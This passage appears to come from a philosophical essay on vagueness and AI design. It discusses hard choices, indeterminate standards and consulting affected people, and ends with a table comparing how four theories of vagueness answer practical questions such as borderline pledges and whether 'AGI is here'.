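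They also draw a more useful distinction, between uncertainty about standards that a system could learn and cases where people have not yet agreed on a standard. This is close to Williams's contrast between the unknown and the indeterminate. If patients and nurses have never decided how much risk is acceptable on a ward, no amount of data about their past choices will contain the answer, and somebody has to ask them. Dobbe and colleagues recommend asking the people a system affects, and giving them ways to object, throughout its development.

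They base their idea of a hard choice on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of options that are comparable even though neither is better and the two aren't equally good. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that choices between conflicting values are choices under indeterminacy, and that his theory explains the features Chang identified. If he is right, hard choices in AI design raise the same problem as a pledge with a borderline condition.

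### Where the theories part

The table compares the four theories on these practical questions. The supervaluationist entry in the last row follows Williams's account, which not all supervaluationists accept.

| Practical question | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degree theories | Contextualism | Do they part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the clear cases stay clear? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
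| May people set an exact threshold of their own? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is a borderline question worth researching once the ordinary facts are known? | No, unless data could reveal the cutoff | No | No | Only to learn which standard applies | Slightly |
| Must one of two people who disagree be mistaken? | Yes | No | No, each is partly right | Not if their standards differ | Yes |
| Is it safe to argue "AGI is here or it is not; either way, do X"? | Yes | Yes, unless the argument mentions truth or definiteness | Yes with Edgington's rules, not with the max rule | Yes, if the standard stays fixed | Sometimes |
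| What should someone do about a pledge with a borderline condition? | Weigh the outcomes by their probability | Anything that is best on some acceptable reading, consistently | Weigh the outcomes by degree of truth | Settle on a standard and keep to it | Yes, unless the pledge has a settlement rule |
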